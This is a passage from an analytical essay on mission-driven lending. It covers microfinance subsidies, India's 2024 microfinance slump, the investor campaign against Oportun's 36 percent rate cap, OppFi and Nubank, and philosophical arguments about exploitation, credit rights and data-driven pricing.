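Subsidy was also widespread. In *The Microfinance Business Model* (2018), the same economists studied 1,335 lenders with 80.1 million borrowers between 2005 and 2009. Their measure of subsidy included grants, cheap loans, and shareholders' money that earned less than a commercial investor would want. The average subsidy was $132 per borrower, but the median lender used $26, and a quarter of lenders used none. Since trials have found small average benefits from microcredit, a subsidy of $26 may be worthwhile, but $132 is harder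 to justify. The range is also evidence against both the claim that microfinance covers its own costs and the claim that it can't.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for mission drift in eleven years of data on lenders that rating agencies had assessed. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved towards city customers. Lenders that earned more per client did tend to make larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs. A lender can therefore offset some of the tendency towards larger loans by cutting its costs. Lenders that pay for a rating are probably better run than most, so the result may make the industry look better than it is.

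### India's second round of trouble

Indian microfinance recovered from its 2010 crisis, and in 2022 the Reserve Bank removed its limits on what lenders could charge. Repayments deteriorated again in 2024, this time in several states, and many borrowers once more had loans from several lenders. In October 2024 the Reserve Bank ordered four finance companies, two of them microfinance lenders, to stop making new loans because of excessive pricing. It lifted the last of these orders in January 2025. The industry association tightened its rules to limit each borrower to three microfinance lenders and a total of 200,000 rupees in microfinance debt. Karnataka passed a law against coercive collection. Total microfinance lending shrank by more than a tenth in the year to March 2025.

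Breza and Kinnan's results are the best argument for public support of the sector in such a slump, because they show that a sudden loss of credit hurts whole districts, including people who never borrowed. But a rescue would protect investors who profited from the boom and encourage another one. Supporting new loans to borrowers with few other debts would help restore credit at less cost than covering old losses.

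### Warning signs

Some of the signs in these cases were visible before anything went wrong, and they apply to lenders of any kind.

- **Costs fall or profits soar, but prices barely move.** The question to put to the owners is what other funding they turned down, and how much cheaper it would have made the loans.
- **Growth outruns the lender's own rules.** SKS's limit of 36 groups a month was useful because anyone with the sales records could see officers breaking it. A digital lender's equivalent might be its limit on how fast a customer's credit can rise.
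- **The lender passes on the risk of default.** Before its flotation, SKS sold more of its loans to banks, which took on most of the risk. That left it freer to make bigger loans and with less to lose if they failed.
- **Repayment is nearly perfect while borrowers' other debts are growing.** Credit bureau records can show how many borrowers repay one lender with money from another.
- **Collectors change their methods.** SKS required agents to collect only in public, to limit coercion, but frustrated agents began going door to door.
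- **Bad news doesn't reach the board, or leaves no trace there.** A former SKS employee said that directors received a 55-page presentation by the founder, Vikram Akula, about the seven suicides. The minutes don't mention it, and the man who later became interim chairman denied that Akula had presented it.

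## What investors ask of fintech lenders with a mission

Critics of Compartamos thought its investors had earned too much from poor borrowers. An investor in Oportun, an American lender to people with little or poor credit history, complained that borrowers were paying too little. Oportun had promised in 2020 to charge nobody more than 36 percent a year. The investor campaigned against that limit in 2025, and in July 2026 Oportun launched a pricing system it had planned as a way to exceed the limit.

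### The promise

In July 2020, Oportun announced a 36 percent cap on the APR of its loans (Oportun, 2020). Its average APR was already 34 percent, so the cap mattered mainly to riskier borrowers who had been paying more than 36 percent. Raul Vazquez, then chief executive, said Oportun could afford the cap because it had grown and its risk models had improved. He also said the cap would disprove the idea that small loans to people with little access to banks have to cost more than 36 percent.

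Oportun called the cap "all-in", meaning it would not make up for lost interest by selling extras such as credit insurance. It also dropped all its pending debt-collection lawsuits and promised to file over 60 percent fewer in future. According to American Banker's *Oportun CEO Vazquez to step down after investor pressure*, the cap followed media scrutiny of how Oportun collected debts. Outside pressure therefore helped create the promise as well as weaken it.

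### The case against the cap

By 2025 Oportun's shareholders had much to complain about. The company's share price fell about 76 percent between September 2019 and March 2023, according to Findell Capital Management's *Findell Capital Releases Presentation on Oportun Financial* (2025). In late 2024 Oportun borrowed $235 million at 15 percent interest and had to give the lenders the right to buy about a tenth of the company for almost nothing.

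Findell, an investment firm that owned about 9.5 percent of Oportun, blamed costly acquisitions, high running costs and a board with too little lending experience. It wanted to replace Vazquez on the board with its own candidate and to have the cap removed. Brian Finn, who runs Findell, said that without the cap Oportun could raise its average rate by 2.5 percentage points.

On loans of about $2.65 billion, that would bring in $66 million a year if nothing else changed. Meeting Findell's target of $325 million a year for running costs would save only $37 million compared with Oportun's 2025 spending. At Oportun's June 2026 level of debt, each extra dollar of pre-tax profit per $100 of loans adds about $6.40 per $100 of shareholders' equity.

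Finn argued that borrowers would gain too. By his figures, borrowing $1,500 costs about $500 at Oportun, $1,000 from another instalment lender and $3,500 from an online payday lender. He thought Oportun's price might rise to between $530 and $550. That is roughly right if all borrowers' rates rise by 2.5 points, since a $1,500 loan over 20 months costs about $500 at 35 percent and $540 at 37.5 percent. But Finn also said that only some loans needed to go above 36 percent. If those loans were at 50 percent, they would have to make up about a sixth of the portfolio to raise the average by 2.5 points, and borrowing $1,500 at that rate would cost about $740. That is much more than $550, though still less than Finn's figures for the other lenders.

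James Gutierrez, who founded Oportun and ran it before Vazquez, backed Findell in an open letter in June 2025. He argued that capping the price of "starter loans" cuts millions of people off from credit. He wrote that Oportun was meant to be an alternative to 400 percent payday loans, "not to walk away from the people who need us most".

A higher price does let a lender serve riskier borrowers. Oportun's running costs are about $14 a year per $100 of loans, and its funding costs are about $6. If it charges 36 percent, it can lend only to groups of borrowers whose expected write-offs are less than about 16 percent of their balances a year. At 50 percent, the limit would be about 30 percent. Some borrowers in the groups between those limits would repay, and would otherwise use a payday lender. But Oportun's loans last about a year on average, so in the riskiest of these groups nearly a third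 of the money might never be repaid, and the loans would damage many borrowers' credit records.

The argument is weaker for very small first loans. Even at 50 percent annual interest, a $500 loan repaid over three months earns only $42, about a third of what Oportun spends to find a customer. Such loans would make sense only if many borrowers borrowed again.

### From the settlement to the new prices

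Oportun fought the campaign, and reported that its costs related to shareholder activism were $2.4 million higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2026. Its profit before tax in the 2025 quarter was $10.1 million. In July 2025 it settled by adding Findell's candidate, Warren Wilcox, to the board. The agreement bars Findell from speaking to reporters. American Banker reported that the settlement concerned the board and that the cap stayed in place.

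About six months later, Oportun announced that Vazquez would leave by April 2026 and described the decision as mutual. The share price jumped 25 percent, probably in part because of the preliminary results Oportun published at the same time.

On his last earnings call, in February 2026, Vazquez himself presented the plan to charge more than 36 percent again. Oportun would charge more on shorter loans to some riskier borrowers, whom it "would otherwise not serve". He reminded investors that the company had charged some people more than 36 percent for most of its history. Oportun would also test slightly lower rates for its best returning customers, but only where competition made that worthwhile. A reliable borrower with no other offers might therefore not get the discount.

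By the next quarter's call, Oportun had signed a letter of intent with a new partner bank for loans with rates above 36 percent, according to MarketBeat. In July it announced a partnership with Column, a nationally chartered bank. Column makes the loans, and Oportun may buy them. Oportun presented the deal as a way to expand access to "responsible credit" and gave no rates. It launched risk-based pricing the same month.

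### Has Oportun gone above 36 percent?

Oportun probably has, but its published results don't settle the question. In August the new chief executive, Doug Bland, told investors that the launch was at an early stage and that Oportun would spend the rest of the year testing, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *Oportun Financial Corp (OPRT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He didn't mention a maximum rate or a number of loans. Byerly reports that in November, managers listed risk-based pricing among the options for winning over more qualified applicants.

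The portfolio yield doesn't show how much Oportun lent above 36 percent either, although it rose from 33.3 to 34.4 percent between the second and third quarters. If Oportun had made $50 million of loans, about a tenth of a normal quarter's lending, at 50 percent instead of 35, the yield on the whole portfolio would have risen by less than 0.3 points. Most of the rise must have another cause, such as the higher origination fees that Oportun cited for a smaller increase in the second quarter. An outsider would need to know the number of new loans above 36 percent and their rates.

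The other parts of the 2020 promise also deserve checking.

| Promise in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No new loan above 36 percent | Risk-based pricing since July, with no published count of loans above 36 percent |
| No extra charges through products such as credit insurance | A "payment protection" product since April, for borrowers whose payments are disrupted |
| Over 60 percent fewer collection lawsuits | Spending on debt recovery and court filings up $0.6 million in the first half of the year |

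None of this proves that Oportun broke a promise. The payment protection may be free or cheap, and a lender can spend more on courts while filing far fewer cases than before 2020. But if borrowers pay for the protection, a loan with a 36 percent APR could cost them more than the "all-in" cap was supposed to allow.

### Fewer new borrowers

While investors argued about the cap, Oportun was shifting its lending towards people who had borrowed before. It had taken on more new customers than it expected in the first half of 2025, and new customers default more often. So far, this shift has probably affected more people than the new prices have.

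| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lending to returning borrowers | 64% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Secured loans as a share of all loans, at end of period | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Loans written off, at a yearly rate | 12.0% | 12.3% (last quarter) | 12.0% | 10.6% |

In the transcript of the August call, the 82 percent is "up 64%" from a year earlier, almost certainly a slip for "up from 64 percent", which matches the share Oportun had already given for the first half of 2025. Total lending hardly changed, from $481 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $488 million a year later. At those shares, lending to new borrowers fell by half, from about $173 million to $88 million.

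Bland said the cut was deliberate. He also said that rebuilding growth in new customers was one of his priorities, and Oportun introduced a new credit model for them in June. The third-quarter share is slightly better for new borrowers, but a two-point difference could easily be noise.

Applicants were already finding it harder to borrow. In 2025 Oportun's lending grew by 10 percent while the number of applications grew by more than 20 percent, so it lent at least 8 percent less per application. Some of the extra applicants may have been poor risks whom any lender would refuse. On the August call an analyst asked for the approval rate, and Bland talked about improving the models but did not give the rate.

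Secured loans narrow access in a different way. An Oportun borrower who pledges a car can usually borrow about twice as much as on an unsecured loan. Losses on secured loans were more than six percentage points lower than on unsecured loans in 2025. The lower risk can justify a larger loan or a better rate, but someone without a car can't get a secured loan, and a borrower who defaults may lose the car they need to get to work. Secured loans are still only a tenth of Oportun's portfolio, though new secured lending grew by 24 percent in the year to the third quarter.

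### Retreat or survival?

The charitable reading is that Oportun had to stay solvent to serve anyone, so it pulled back to safer loans, paid down its most expensive debt, and can now lend to more new borrowers. It lost about $79 million in 2024, going by the improvement it reported for 2025. At the worst point it owed $8.70 for every dollar of shareholders' money, so it couldn't absorb many mistakes about new customers. Returning borrowers were once new borrowers too, and serving them well is part of the mission.

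On a critical reading, Oportun's emergency had passed before the new prices took effect. The company made a profit of $25 million in 2025 with the cap in place. By the third quarter of 2026 its return on equity was 21.6 percent, within its own target of 20 to 28 percent, and loans above 36 percent can have contributed very little to that. Findell's target was above 40 percent, far more than Oportun needed to survive. Most of the recovery came from lower running costs, cheaper funding and lower losses.

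I find the critical reading more convincing on prices and the charitable one more convincing on the 2025 pullback, when losses on new customers were a real threat. But Oportun kept its cap and recovered partly by turning away new borrowers. It could probably have accepted more of them by charging more, so a strict defender of the cap has to accept some of the fall in new lending as a consequence. The test over the next year is whether lending to new borrowers recovers as rates go up. If rates rise and four-fifths of the money still goes to returning customers, it will be hard to argue that Oportun raised rates for the sake of inclusion.

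### How the cost of money reaches borrowers

Findell's campaign was unusually public. Investors mostly influence loans through the price and conditions of the money they supply, and Oportun uses several kinds.

Oportun first pays for new loans with warehouse lines, which are credit lines secured on those loans. It then pools the loans and sells notes backed by the repayments, a process called securitisation. In February 2026 it raised $485 million this way at 5.32 percent. The 15 percent loan from 2024 was down to $135 million by June. That was about 5 percent of Oportun's debt but roughly 12 percent of its interest bill.

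The effect of dearer money depends on whether a lender has a cap. The table assumes running costs of 14 percent and no profit.

| Cost of money | Highest loss rate a lender can accept at a 36% price | Price it needs if losses stay at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 34% |
| 6% | 16% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 15% | 7% | 45% |

When funding costs rise, a lender with an interest rate cap has to refuse its riskier applicants, while a lender without one can accept them and charge more. When funding costs fall, both lenders can charge less or approve more applicants, but neither has to. Oportun, for example, kept its lending standards tight while its funding costs were falling.

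Funders can also decide which loans a lender can make. Buyers of securitised notes care about expected losses on the pool, so a lender that adds riskier borrowers has to pay those buyers more interest or set aside a bigger cushion against losses. Oportun said in February that it was looking for new partner banks and warehouse lenders for its loans with rates above 36 percent. A lender that sells its loans outright depends even more on its buyers, because if they stop buying one kind of loan, it has to stop making that kind or find the money elsewhere.

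Publicly listed lenders also face a quarterly deadline. In August Oportun told investors to expect a charge-off rate of 11 percent in the third quarter, give or take 0.15 percentage points. On its loan book, 0.15 points is about $1 million in a quarter, which is equivalent to 400 of its about 1.1 million active customers each defaulting on $2,500. With so little room for error, a manager's safest course is to lend to people who have already repaid a loan.

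The delay between lending and losses makes this more tempting. Oportun writes off a loan once it is 120 days overdue, and it blamed its high losses in early 2026 on the new customers it took on the previous year. When a lender cuts new lending, its accounts improve later, but they don't show the people it refused.

Shareholders sometimes want a lender to expand access. On Oportun's February call, one analyst asked what would persuade the company to loosen its lending standards, and another asked how many more customers it could reach by charging over 36 percent. The analysts wanted growth as well as low losses, and raising prices is one of the few ways a lender can offer both.

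### OppFi, which never promised a cap

OppFi also describes its mission as widening access, but it charges as much as 195 percent APR, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *OppFi National Bank Comments FDIC with Attachment A* (2026). Over nine months, a loan at that rate costs about $97 per $100 borrowed, compared with $16 at 36 percent.

OppFi argues that its customers have nowhere cheaper to borrow, and its referral figures give that some support. It has made no promise about price for investors to attack, so it can lend to people Oportun would refuse at any rate Oportun is likely to charge. If access is the only test, OppFi may well do better than Oportun.

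The National Consumer Law Center replies that OppFi targets people who are already struggling, and that up to 45 states ban loans at its rates, depending on loan size. OppFi gets around those limits by lending through partner banks. It now wants to buy a national bank. Federal law generally lets a national bank charge customers in other states the rates its home state allows, so OppFi would no longer need a partner to lend across state lines.

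Owning a bank could also let OppFi fund its loans more cheaply, with deposits, but that alone would do little for borrowers. If OppFi's funding costs fell by five percentage points and it passed on the whole saving, a loan at 160 percent would still cost about 155 percent. A point in the plan's favour is that federal bank examiners would supervise OppFi directly. The National Consumer Law Center fears that approval would make triple-digit rates look respectable because a national bank was charging them. It also questions OppFi's controls against money laundering, objects to a planned move into short-term payday lending, and wants public hearings.

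Democratic senators Chris Van Hollen and Elizabeth Warren opposed the purchase in October 2026 and accused OppFi of "predatory lending practices" (PYMNTS, *OppFi’s Banking Ambitions Opposed by Senate Democrats*, 2026). OppFi was still pursuing its banking plans at the end of that month, when it reported a 3.8 percent fall in revenue (PYMNTS, *OppFi Revenue Dips 3.8% Amid Muted Borrower Sentiment*, 2026). Regulators could ask OppFi what it would charge borrowers once it had cheaper funding, and make those prices a condition of approval.

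### Lending to people with salaries

Lenders in poorer countries can reduce their risk by lending to people with formal jobs. An employer can deduct repayments from wages, so most borrowers default only if they lose their job. Facio, the Brazilian salary lender, charges about a quarter of M-Shwari's monthly fee.

Most workers in sub-Saharan Africa have no formal job, so a phone lender there that moved from market traders to salaried staff would leave behind many of the people it set out to serve. Its default rate would fall, and so would its prices, which would be good for borrowers such as teachers and nurses. Its social report might look better than before. Counting new borrowers by type of work would reveal the change.

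### Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank that began in Brazil with a credit card that had no annual fee, is the best-known example of reach and profit growing together. Its parent company, Nu Holdings, listed in New York in December 2021 and ended that year with 53.9 million customers and a loss of $165 million. For 2024 it reported 114.2 million customers and a profit of $1.97 billion, or about $17 per customer.

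Low costs explain much of this. In 2024, serving an active customer cost Nubank less than a dollar a month and brought in about $11 in revenue. With a gap that wide, a bank can afford to keep customers who hold small balances and rarely borrow, and it can start people on low credit limits while it learns whether they repay. Oportun, which has to find and check a borrower for each loan, is much less able to do either.

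Nubank's founder controls most of the shareholder votes, so an investor with a tenth of the shares could not pressure the company the way Findell pressured Oportun. This control protects a mission only as long as the founder cares about it.

Nubank's customer total overstates what it has done for underserved borrowers, because it includes people who have an account but no loan and people who also bank elsewhere. Average interest rates on unpaid credit card balances in Brazil are often above 400 percent a year, so some of Nubank's profit may come from customers who would have been better off borrowing less. Nubank is good evidence that a listed company can both serve far more people and make far more money. To be evidence for a dual mandate in lending, it would need to show how many of its borrowers had no earlier access to credit and what those borrowers paid for their loans.

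## Whether the terms are fair

A borrower can gain from a loan and still have a reasonable complaint about its terms. Philosophers have argued about such cases for centuries, and many of their disagreements depend on facts that a lender could supply.

### Can a helpful loan exploit the borrower?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which doesn't have to leave them worse off. In one of its examples, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains, because the water saves her life, but the seller still seems to have wronged her.

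It is harder to say what makes the price unfair. One might think that the seller takes too large a share of what the two of them gain. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the gain, and by that test she is exploiting the seller. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what the same thing would cost in a competitive market where nobody is badly informed or under undue pressure. Applied to a loan, the argument runs:

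1. A fair price is what informed borrowers would pay if lenders had to compete for them.
2. This borrower paid more than that because she had nowhere else to go, and the lender kept the difference.
3. So the lender exploited her, even though the loan helped her.

Compartamos, the Mexican microlender, is a good test because its costs are public. In the mid-2000s, a trader who owed it $440 on average over a year paid about $380 in interest, before tax. If the stock she bought with the loan earned her $500, she was $120 better off and right to borrow. But on CGAP's figures, Compartamos could have charged 68 percent, or about $300 a year, and still made a normal profit. If competition would have brought the rate down that far, Compartamos overcharged her by $80.

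Microfinance lenders reply that their rates have to cover all their costs so that they can keep serving their clients without subsidies and pay for rapid growth, according to *The new moneylenders* (2009). Covering costs justifies the $300, which already includes a normal profit. Only growth could justify the other $80, but borrowers who pay for a company's expansion are supplying capital, as shareholders do, without getting any shares.

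The true overcharge could be smaller, since investors in a young microlender might have demanded more than a bank's usual return. Knowing what rate a well-funded rival would have charged would settle the question. Compartamos later charged less, which suggests that its earlier rate was higher than it needed to be, though its costs may also have fallen.

A loan that looks much worse can also pass Wertheimer's test. The $50 loan in the earlier example breaks even only at 170 percent a year, so a lender that charges that rate is not exploiting anyone by this standard. To judge OppFi's $2,000 loan, an outsider would need to know what such loans cost OppFi, including defaults.

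Some philosophers think this is too lenient on lenders, because lenders in a competitive market can still profit from desperate people. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that an exchange is unfair if one side profits from the other's unmet basic needs without meeting them. This principle is appealing, but it doesn't determine a fair price for a single loan, because no $50 loan can meet all of someone's needs.

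Others deny that a helpful loan can be seriously wrong at any price. They argue that a lender has a right not to lend, and nobody would blame it for refusing. If it lends, both sides gain, the borrower agrees and nobody else is hurt, so lending can't be worse than refusing. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt this argument, known as the nonworseness claim. A company doesn't have to hire anyone, but it owes safe conditions to the people it hires. Likewise, a lender can be free to refuse someone but obliged to charge fairly if it lends. The argument also depends on borrowers gaining, and in the microcredit trials some lost income.

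Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages use both the nonworseness claim and Wertheimer's idea that exploitative prices come from defective markets. Similarly, a lender with many rivals has a better defence than one that says only that its customers are better off.

Even if a price is unfair, banning it may leave the borrower with no loan. Wertheimer thinks a price limit can help when the seller has a monopoly, because the seller may prefer a lower price to no sale. Compartamos's trader would probably have kept her loan under a 70 percent cap but lost it under a 36 percent cap.

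### Is anyone owed a loan?

The nonworseness claim assumes that lenders may turn people away. In 1986 Muhammad Yunus called credit a "fundamental human right" that states and the world community must guarantee if existing lenders don't. Gershman and Morduch (2011), in *Credit Is Not a Right*, interpret the argument as being that people must have a right to credit because they have a right to food, shelter and health, and credit is such a powerful way to get them.

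In *Should access to credit be a right?*, Hudon sets out arguments on both sides and writes that credit can be declared a right if access to it directly brings development, less poverty and better lives for all. The evidence falls well short of showing that it does. Gershman and Morduch cite a study of small businesses in Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami, in which extra capital raised profits substantially at the average business run by a man but not at the average one run by a woman. Half of the women lost money on it. The randomised trials of microcredit have found small average benefits.

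A right also needs someone with a duty to fulfil it. If the government has that duty, it becomes the lender of last resort to the poor, but microcredit grew out of the belief that governments lend badly. Reports of poor repayment at Kenya's Hustler Fund support that belief.

Gershman and Morduch attribute to Hudon the milder idea of a "goal right", an aim for society to work towards. They worry that a goal without a clear duty would become empty words, and that calling every useful thing a right weakens the rights people already have. They prefer a narrower right not to face discrimination. A government could respect that right by abolishing rules that require a husband's signature on his wife's loan, or by helping people get the identity papers that lenders ask for.

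Meyer, in *The Right to Credit*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on credit reducing poverty:

1. The state uses force to stop people from using what others own.
2. It may do this only under rules that no citizen has good reason to reject.
3. Someone who could repay a loan has good reason to reject rules that give them no claim to one, because such a claim would put no comparable burden on anyone else.
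4. So a society with private property owes credit to people who could repay it.

In Meyer's view, banks as a group must lend to creditworthy people at reasonable rates. The state must keep the financial system stable and help other people become creditworthy for important purposes, such as buying a home in places with few homes to rent.

Meyer's case is stronger than Yunus's, but it covers fewer people. It applies to those who are short of cash now but will earn enough to repay, and Meyer opposes using credit to make up for low income. Many fintech customers borrow for groceries or rent. Meyer's case covers them if they are short this week but not if they are short every month, and a year of bank transactions would usually show which.

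Meyer's right also does little to limit price. He suggests that a rate stops being reasonable once it makes the borrower's project unviable. For the trader who earned $500 from a balance of $440, that limit is about 114 percent, so Compartamos's rate would count as reasonable.

### Predatory inclusion and the price of risk

Some groups have gained access to credit only after long exclusion, and on bad terms. Seamster and Charron-Chénier's *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt* uses "predatory inclusion" to describe lenders offering Black households services they need, but on exploitative terms that limit or eliminate the long-term benefits. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Black Student Debt Webinar Slides* (2024) define the term more broadly, to cover any previously excluded group.

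The best-known historical case is American housing. For decades, lenders refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Taylor's *Race for Profit* describes later programmes that encouraged Black homeownership. These made a great deal of money for estate agents and mortgage lenders, but had led to tens of thousands of foreclosures by the end of the 1970s. Black buyers had gained access to ordinary mortgages, but "on more expensive and comparatively unequal terms" (Taylor, quoted in a Society and Space review).

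According to an essay from the LPE Project, Alan Greenspan, who advised Richard Nixon, argued that lenders in segregated Black neighbourhoods were not exploiting anyone, because lending there was riskier and they had to charge more. Lenders still use this defence. It is the logic of risk-based pricing, which ignores what caused the risk.

Critics reply that the cause of these borrowers' weak position matters. Exclusion left them with less wealth and fewer lenders to choose from. Critics argue that if a lender profits from this on terms that leave borrowers no better off in the long run, it is taking advantage of the exclusion it claims to end.

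However, profiting from an injustice is not always exploitation. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime without wronging the owner. Critics therefore need to show that something is wrong with the loans themselves. The Institute for Research on Poverty lists three ways in which debt can differ by race:

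- **Products.** Black households are more than twice as likely as white ones to use payday loans, according to Charron-Chénier's *Predatory Inclusion in Consumer Credit*. A payday lender that charges everyone $15 per $100 isn't pricing by risk, so Greenspan's defence doesn't explain that gap.
- **Terms.** Lenders may charge one group more than another for the same risk. The audit of a large American platform found no such overcharging of Black borrowers.
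- **Outcomes.** Fairly priced loans can still leave one group worse off. The audit didn't measure whether the loans improved anyone's finances.

*Predatory Inclusion*, a page of notes on the idea, adds that the new lender targets the excluded group. Any lender with a dual mandate does this too, so targeting alone can't make lending predatory. To tell predatory inclusion from ordinary risk-based pricing, one would compare what people of equal risk in different groups pay, then check whether borrowers are better off several years later than similar people who didn't get the loan.

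### Inclusion as extraction

Bateman and Teixeira (2022), in *The Promises and Perils of Investor-Driven Fintech*, accuse fintech companies in poorer countries of "digital extractivism". They accept that mobile money made financial services cheaper and easier for poor people to use. But they argue that the early gains give way to heavy personal debts, too many tiny businesses competing for the same customers, and profits that flow to investors abroad.

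Their main example is M-Pesa, the mobile money service that M-Shwari was built on. They say its part-owner Vodafone lobbied for a near-monopoly, and that M-Pesa charged very high fees until the Kenyan government forced it to cut them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

If M-Pesa is overpriced, its customers have a good complaint, but they would have the same complaint if all its owners were Kenyan. Profits sent abroad don't prove that customers are worse off, since an overpriced service can still be worth having. The evidence on debt is less clear. Access to M-Shwari helped households cope with bad luck, but Bateman and Teixeira expect much of the harm from debt to come later.

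They prefer the approach of Maricá, a Brazilian city whose own bank runs a community digital currency meant to keep money in the local economy, though they describe it as a modest scheme with problems still to solve. A fair test would compare the finances of Maricá's residents with those of similar people who use commercial apps, and count any public money the scheme needs.

### Paying with data

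Borrowers also give up personal information to get a loan. In an article for the IMF, Aggarwal reports that people are more likely to repay if they use an iPhone, have a large and stable social network, or spend longer scrolling through a lender's terms and conditions. Aggarwal argues that using such data can threaten privacy and dignity, and that people may stop acting freely if anything they do could count against them.

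The borrower's agreement may not answer this objection. Agreement justifies the use of data only if the borrower knew what that use involved and could realistically refuse. Someone who joins a dating app agrees to share personal details with possible partners, not with lenders. And someone with no credit record who refuses to share their phone data may get no loan.

Lenders can answer that every applicant has to give up some personal information. Banks ask for payslips and account statements and turn away people who won't provide them. An applicant with little credit history may have only phone data to offer. Aggarwal partly accepts this defence and adds that better access to credit can itself increase a person's autonomy and dignity.

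That is a good defence of using data that greatly improve prediction. On the $50 loan, halving the default rate from 8 to 4 percent cuts the break-even fee by $2.38. If reading customers' messages lowered the rate only from 8 to 7.8 percent, the fee would fall by 12 cents, and few people would let a lender read their messages to save that much. Lenders can find out how much each kind of data helps by leaving it out of the model and seeing how much worse the predictions get.

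Borrowers also give up personal data, and someone who borrows $5 may reveal as much as someone who borrows $500. Repaying the loan doesn't make that information private again. Aggarwal warns that lenders can use it to target vulnerable people with bad offers or to collect debts more intrusively.

Letting applicants choose whether to share their data helps them less than one might expect. Suppose three applicants have default risks of 2, 10 and 18 percent, and a lender that can't tell them apart treats each as a 10 percent risk. The safest applicant shares her data to get a lower interest rate. The lender now treats the other two as 14 percent risks, so the middle one shares too. The last applicant is then charged the rate for an 18 percent risk, whether he shares or not. Offering a small first loan to people who keep their data private would give them a more useful choice, because they could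 show they are creditworthy by repaying it.

### When safe borrowers stop paying for risky ones

The riskiest of those three applicants had benefited because the lender couldn't tell borrowers apart. In that situation, safe borrowers pay more than they cost the lender, and risky ones pay less. Aggarwal notes that more accurate scoring ends this cross-subsidy. The table shows the effect on 100 borrowers who each take the $50 loan, at prices where the lender breaks even.

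| Borrowers | Default rate | Fee if everyone pays the same | Fee if the price follows risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safer | 4% | $7.07 | $4.69 |
| 50 riskier | 12% | $7.07 | $9.66 |

The riskier borrowers could argue that they didn't choose the illness or insecure job that makes them risky. Borrowers used to share the cost of that bad luck, so each paid only a little of it. The new prices shift money from unlucky borrowers to luckier ones.

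The safer borrowers could reply that many of them are poor too, and that nobody asked if they wanted to pay $2.38 a month towards other people's defaults. If society wants to help unlucky people, taxpayers can better afford it than market traders using the same app. The subsidy also may not last, because if the safer borrowers won't pay more than $6, they will leave, and the lender will have to charge everyone else $9.66.

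If the safer and riskier borrowers are equally poor, the safer ones have the better argument, but if the riskier ones are much poorer, they do. A lender could survey both groups to find out how poor each is. It should not assume that the borrowers who lose out are always the poorest.

Some risk comes from people's own choices, and protecting them from the consequences could encourage recklessness. But a lender can seldom tell from a score whether a borrower is reckless or had a mother fall ill. Pricing by risk isn't truly individual either. Of the 50 riskier borrowers, 44 repay, and each of them pays $9.66 to cover the six who don't, only because their records looked similar.

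Borrowers have a stronger complaint when a lender uses data to identify who will accept a higher price. John Locke argued that a merchant may charge the going rate, even a high one during a famine, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. A lender that charges someone more because they have no other offers does the same on a smaller scale.

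The difference in risk justifies a gap of $4.97 between the two fees in the table. If the riskier borrowers paid $12, they would be paying $2.34 more than their risk justifies. Comparing the returns on loans to different groups can reveal such an overcharge, as in the audit that found women paying too much for their risk.

### Reasons, appeals and who answers for harm

Borrowers can rarely detect an unfair price or refusal, because they see only their own. In *Economic and Normative Implications of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal researcher Holli Sargeant discusses complaints from women that Goldman Sachs had refused them an Apple Card or given them lower limits than their husbands. Aggarwal treats the case as an example of discrimination, but New York State investigated and found valid reasons for the differences. If the women had known those reasons from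 the start, they might have been reassured or had something specific to dispute.

Meyer argues that lenders owe applicants a competent assessment, though not a perfect one. Some mistakes are obvious only to the applicant, so a lender that gives no reasons will leave them uncorrected. Saying "your score is too low" doesn't help the applicant spot them. If a lender in Nairobi tells a woman that her phone number is linked to an unpaid loan from March, she can reply that she only got the number in June, but she also needs to reach someone with the power to change the decision.

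Reviewing appeals is fairly inexpensive. Suppose a lender refuses 30 of every 100 applicants, a fifth of those appeal, and each review costs $5. The six reviews cost $30, which adds about 47 cents to the break-even fee on each of the 70 loans the lender makes. That is affordable on a $50 loan. On a $1.40 loan, the lender could instead correct the record and have the software decide again.

Lenders also worry that giving reasons will teach people to cheat. That worry justifies keeping a model's exact weights secret, but a lender can still tell applicants which debts it counted. With some machine-learning methods, even the lender struggles to say which facts mattered, and Aggarwal warns that this could hide discrimination. A lender that chooses such a model should be able to show that the model predicts much better than one the lender can explain.

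A lender can judge whether appeals are worthwhile by tracking how many succeed and whether the applicants approved on appeal repay their loans. If many of them repay, the lender has been turning away good customers.

When a bank supplies the money, a platform finds the customer and a third company supplies the score, a borrower may not know whom to complain to, and each company can blame the others. Gershman and Morduch quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that rights are ineffective unless specific people or institutions have the duty to secure them. Sargeant argues that a company can't treat a software model as if it had acted alone, because the model is a set of decision rules that somebody designed.

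Among the companies, responsibility should follow control.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score overstates women's risk | The model supplier, and the platform if it never tested the score on its own customers | Predicted and actual default rates by gender |
| The cut-off excludes people who would repay | Whichever company set it | Dated records of each change, and results from random approvals |
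| Late fees are higher than advertised | The company that charges them, and the bank if it never checked | Published terms and payment records |

Borrowers can't be expected to work out which company is responsible for a problem. It is fairer for the lender named in the contract to answer to them for everything, then recover the cost from its partners. Unlike a borrower, a bank can demand a partner's records before it signs a contract. Banks may still object that they can't watch everything a partner does, and some may stop working with small platforms.

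Ignorance isn't much of an excuse either. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that people exploit someone if they gain unfairly and believe, or should have believed, that the gain wrongs that person. Kutchova charged more than its advertised late fee in Malawi, and anyone at the companies involved would have noticed if they had compared the terms with the payment records.

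## Ways to hold a lender to both aims

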